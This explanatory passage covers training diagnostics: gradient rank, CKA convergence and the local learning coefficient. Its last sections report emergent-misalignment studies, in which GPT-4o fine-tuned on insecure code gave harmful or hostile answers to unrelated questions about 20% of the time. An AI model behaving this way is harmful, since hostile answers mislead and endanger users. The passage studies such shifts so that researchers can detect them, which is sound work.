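Diehl Martinez and colleagues then asked whether layers that settled early also had gradients of high rank. They counted a layer as early if its similarity reached 0.45 within the first 10 per cent of training, and its gradient rank as high if it was at least 90 per cent of the largest in the model at the end of training. The table gives the correlation between these two yes-or-no labels, where 1 is a perfect match.

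| Weights | Layers | Attention | Feed-forward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 70 million | 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 160 million | 12 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 410 million | 24 | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| 1.4 billion | 24 | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 2.8 billion | 32 | 0.52 | 0.18 |

The perfect scores come from a model with only six layers. If three layers met each criterion, the labels would match perfectly by chance one time in 20. The correlation is weakest in the largest model, which has the most layers to compare. Layer position could also explain much of the correlation, since later layers in the smaller models settled later and had less stable gradient ranks. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe the link as purely correlational.

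Low gradient rank is ambiguous too. The paper associates it with slow convergence in small models, but attributes the low average rank of the attention gradients in the largest model to its layers having already converged. A layer's gradient rank is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the layer has converged.

Noise affects a gradient's effective rank as well as its norm. Suppose a gradient has one singular value of 10 from the signal and 99 of 0.1 from noise, which gives an effective rank of about 20. Quadrupling the batch size halves the noise and lowers the effective rank to about 9, although the network has not changed. The learning rate schedule affects CKA in a similar way. When the learning rate is low at the end of training, the activations barely change, so every layer approaches its final state whether or not it has learned what the task requires.

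Measuring these quantities also requires saved activations and full gradient matrices, which ordinary logs don't contain. Diehl Martinez and others later developed Pico, a toolkit that trains small language models and saves both alongside the weights. This makes the measurements easier to repeat during a run, but researchers would still have to change the rank deliberately to find out whether it affects convergence.

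### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient measures how much freedom the weights have around a checkpoint. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same function. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at a minimum. As $\varepsilon$ becomes small, and apart from a logarithmic factor,

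$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient. For a network with two weights and loss $\tfrac12(x^2+y^2)$, the region is a disc of area $2\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the loss is $\tfrac12x^2$ and $y$ has no effect, the region is a strip whose width is proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = \tfrac12$. An ordinary bowl-shaped minimum in $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$, and a lower value means the function constrains the weights less.

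In theory, the length of scale-invariant weights does not affect the coefficient $\lambda$, so it comes closer to describing the function than any of the usual logged numbers.

Computing the volume directly is impossible for a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, start from the checkpoint $w^*$ and take many small gradient steps with added noise, while a weak pull keeps the weights nearby. With $n$ training examples, they estimate

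$$\hat\lambda = \frac{n}{\log n}\Bigl(\overline{L(w)} - L(w^*)\Bigr)$$

where the bar denotes the average over the weights that the noisy steps visit. If $n$ is a million and the loss rises by 0.001 on average, the estimate is about 72. If the weights have more room to move without harm, the loss rises less and the estimate is lower.

This estimate takes a lot of computation. Running four sequences of 1,000 noisy steps at each of Pythia's 154 checkpoints would require 616,000 gradients, more than four times as many as the training run used, although each can use a smaller batch. The estimate also depends on the size of the noisy steps and the strength of the pull, so changing the weight norm can affect it even though the theoretical value stays the same.

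Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*, applied the method to a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. They divided training into stages at the points where the estimated coefficient levelled off, then examined the model in each stage. The model first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer common phrases. Next it developed attention to the previous token, and then induction heads.

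The stages correspond to recognisable changes in structure, which makes this better evidence than a bump in the gradient norm. But the coefficient is one number for the whole network, so the researchers still had to inspect the attention heads to find out what had formed. They also looked for structure in stages the coefficient had already marked out, so the evidence shows only that the changes happened at the same time. A stronger test would be to prevent the induction heads from forming and measure the coefficient again.

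### Training loss and broad misalignment

During fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset, a falling loss can reveal little about what a model has learned. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 answers containing code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time. They call this emergent misalignment because the training data contained no such answers.

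They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The loss measures how well a model predicts the code, which is the same in both datasets, so a model can reach a low loss whether or not it becomes broadly misaligned.

Within one run, the loss may still correlate with misalignment, because the loss falls and harmful answers become more common as training continues. This correlation is little help in predicting what would happen with other data. A more useful comparison would take models trained to the same loss on different datasets and compare their answers to questions unrelated to the training task.

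The gradient norm was more informative in a simpler experiment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) made a model broadly misaligned by training only an adapter, a small set of added weights that changed one layer's output along a single direction. This direction turned sharply during a short part of training, close to a peak in the gradient norm. With the adapter's effect amplified, harmful answers also became much more common around that point in training. Training changed only the adapter, so the adapter must have produced the new behaviour. This is a rare case in which a training log, a model's structure and its behaviour all changed at about the same time.

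Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, compared the answers that models gave at different points during this kind of fine-tuning. Even here, the main change in behaviour came after the gradient norm peaked, so someone who tested a model only at the peak could have missed it.
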